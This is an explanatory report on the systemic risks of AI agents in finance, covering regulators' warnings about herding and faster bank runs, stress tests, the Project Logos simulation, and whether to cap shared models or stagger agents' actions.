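Financial regulators have done the most work on AI agents, partly because they already had to watch for failures that spread between firms. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) warns that AI agents are connecting financial firms more closely through shared technologies and providers. It adds that recent incidents show how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

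Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thinks harm could arise even if every agent works as intended, for example if many of them move deposits or sell investments in response to the same news. The committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited so far, and wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority.

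The best figures on AI use come from an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It is the fourth in the series that includes the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Business Quarter gives the results for firms that answered the full survey.

| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
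| To act within set limits | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can use agents in several ways. They count firms, not decisions, so the 2% could be small firms or some of the largest. Agents that act within set limits can also have correlated failures. For example, a thousand refund agents with a £50 limit can all pay the wrong customers.

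In the US, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised similar concerns on 16 November 2026 in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). In trading, he is worried about a small group of models with overlapping training data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Heavy reliance on such models could lead to herding that disrupts markets, Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports. Barr also warned that agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm the usual safeguards.

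Suppose a bank has £10 billion in deposits, and customers holding 15% of that money use agents that withdraw it as soon as the bank's share price falls by 10%. If the price falls that far, £1.5 billion could leave within minutes, even though each agent has done what its owner asked. These agents belong to customers, so they don't appear in any bank's inventory. A regulator could ask all banks how much money agents move each day, but the banks would first have to identify which transfers agents made. Barr noted that a bank may be unable to confirm that a customer has authorised an agent to act in their account.

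The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, has 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. According to Business Quarter, they cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. A firm can do all of these well on its own. The practices would improve firms' records and perhaps make them easier to compare, but someone would still have to compare them.

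### Cyber tests and tests of agent behaviour

Early in 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests. The Bank of England rejected the criticism. In a reply published in April, deputy governor Sarah Breeden described two strands of work, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. One adds AI scenarios to tests of firms' cyber and operational defences. In the other, the Bank and foreign regulators use simulations to study whether trading agents could worsen a crisis by herding.

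The two strands answer different questions, and success in one says little about the other.

| | Cyber and operational resilience | Correlated behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Typical start | An attack or an outage | News that reaches many agents at once |
| State of the agents | Disrupted, or used by an attacker | Working as intended |
| What to measure | How quickly firms restore services | How many agents do the same thing, and what it does to prices or deposits |
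| UK work | 2027 resilience test | Project Logos |

Work on resilience is further along. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, which examines how firms and the whole sector respond to an incident and restore services. In October 2026, an industry group simulated an outage at a global cloud provider. An exercise scheduled for December will examine how the authorities would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once. The Bank is also updating CBEST, in which testers attack firms' systems using intelligence about real attackers.

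These exercises cover some shared causes, especially outages that hit many firms at once. At a conference in June, Breeden urged supervisors to stress-test disruptions that affect several firms, according to Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks*. But a bank could restore every payment within an hour and still have agents that sell the same shares at the same time as other firms' agents.

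Project Logos addresses that second danger. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched it in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents will manage portfolios. Researchers will compare the agents' decisions with those of fixed-rule programs to learn which conditions make decisions more or less correlated. They also aim to study amplification under stress and test interventions.

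Such a simulation can show that agents are capable of herding and which remedies might work, but not how alike the agents at real firms are, because each firm has its own prompts, data and risk limits. A regulator could measure this by running isolated copies of every large firm's trading agents on the same 100 market scenarios, with no real money, and correlating their orders. Ross and colleagues have already used this method on bare models. The firms' orders would be commercially sensitive, but secure aggregation could give the regulator the total buying and selling in each scenario without revealing any one firm's orders.

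The committee has got part of what it asked for. The Bank has a date for testing real firms against AI-related disruption, but that date falls after the end of 2026. The Bank's work on correlated behaviour still consists of simulations.

### Limiting shared models or spreading out actions

Researchers disagree about what a regulator should do if it finds that many firms share a weakness. Nagaraj and Lee would limit dependence on any one foundation model before problems occur, since a common shock doesn't average out in a larger fleet. Kohli's simulation of investment agents instead supports changing when and how the agents act, because this reduced tail losses and adding providers did not.

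Nagaraj and Lee also argue that firms won't solve the problem themselves. When failures can spread, part of the benefit of prevention goes to other firms, so each firm spends too little on it. Suppose a safeguard costs a firm £100,000 a year and saves it £60,000, but saves other firms £200,000. The firm won't buy it, although the group would gain £160,000. This argument supports regulation in general, and applies to rules that slow trading as much as to limits on a shared model.

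Limiting how many firms can use the same model can increase failures on ordinary days. Suppose that 30 of the 50 refund firms use Model A, the other 20 use Model B, and a regulator caps each model at 30% of firms. Afterward, 15 firms use A, 15 use B, and 20 have moved to Models C and D, with 10 on each. The concentration index falls from 0.52 to 0.26, and a fault in one model affects at most 15 firms. But if C and D fail on 1.2% of requests instead of 1%, the 20 firms that moved together have 40 more failures a day, or 14,600 a year.

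As in a single fleet, adding suppliers makes faults smaller but more frequent, so the cap is worthwhile only if 30 firms failing at once is much worse than 15 firms failing on each of two days. That is probably true of payments, where banks that still work can cover for those that have failed, but it is less clear for refunds. The cap also helps less if C and D run on the same cloud as A or make many of the same mistakes.

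Spreading out automated actions looks cheaper. Kohli found no measurable cost to clients in the simulation, and a regulator could check firms' thresholds and delays without judging the quality of their models. But a firm that sells on the first day of a price fall usually gets a better price than one that spreads its sales over five days, so firms would have a reason to ignore the rule just when it mattered. Delay also doesn't correct a wrong decision, though it gives people more time to catch it.

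Some alternatives act on everyone at once. A report for the European Systemic Risk Board, ESRB (2025), proposes stronger circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp fall, and changes to capital and liquidity requirements. Circuit breakers work without cooperation between firms, but traders who expect one to trip may rush to sell first, and agents could do so faster than people.

An experiment could settle much of the dispute if its agents decided for themselves when to sell, which Kohli's agents did not. A simulation such as Project Logos could run four versions of the same market.

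| | Agents act as soon as they decide | Agents act at staggered times |
|---|---|---|
| One model | A | B |
| Several models | C | D |

If losses in C are much lower than in A, variety among models helps even without staggering. If losses in C and A are about the same, and losses in B are much lower, Kohli's remedy is the stronger one. The test should include both news that reaches every agent and a fault in one model, because variety among models is more likely to help with the fault. The test also needs many more runs than Ross and colleagues used. Researchers would need about 140 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 15% to 5%.

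Evidence from real firms is also missing. A limit on shared models could help if failures usually rise at firms that share a model, as in the refund example, but not if they rise at firms with the same data feed or selling rule, whatever their model. A regulator can't tell which is the case without combining registers with failure counts.

Until that evidence exists, spreading actions out over time seems the better first step in trading, where much of the damage comes from agents acting at once and the delay appears to have few drawbacks. The case for limiting shared models is stronger for irreversible actions, such as large transfers, where a single wrong decision is harmful whenever it happens.

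### Outside finance

DORA and the UK's critical third party regime cover only the financial sector and its suppliers. An airline, a hospital or a shop can build its entire fleet of AI agents on one model without recording that dependence in any comparable register. The California and New York laws cover models used in any industry, but only for catastrophic harm.

Regulators elsewhere often collect reports on the wrong kind of event for detecting correlated failures. US companies have to report crashes involving self-driving cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A car that stops in a junction hasn't crashed, so a citywide stoppage like the one in San Francisco could barely appear in the crash reports.

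Common tests and pooled counts would work in any industry that can define a failure, but most industries have no one with the power to require them. An industry body could start with volunteers, but the firms with the weakest records would be the least likely to join. Sentinel depends on health data that insurers already hold in a fairly standard form, and no similar data exists for refund agents.

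Insurers may be able to detect some of these failures, because they cover firms in many industries and can ask for an inventory of models and suppliers before they sell a policy. An insurer with 50 airline and retail clients could compare claims from the 30 that use Model A with claims from the other 20. But claims arrive months after the event, and 13 wrong refunds a day would rarely lead to a claim. The insurer would do better to require monthly failure counts as a condition of cover.

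The company that supplies the model can observe the widest range of firms, since its customers come from every industry. It knows within minutes which of them have received a new version. If customers sent back a simple flag for each task that later proved wrong, the supplier could compare the old and new versions across thousands of firms and withdraw a bad update the same day. The supplier would also be the first to know that its own product was at fault, so someone outside the company should have access to the same figures.
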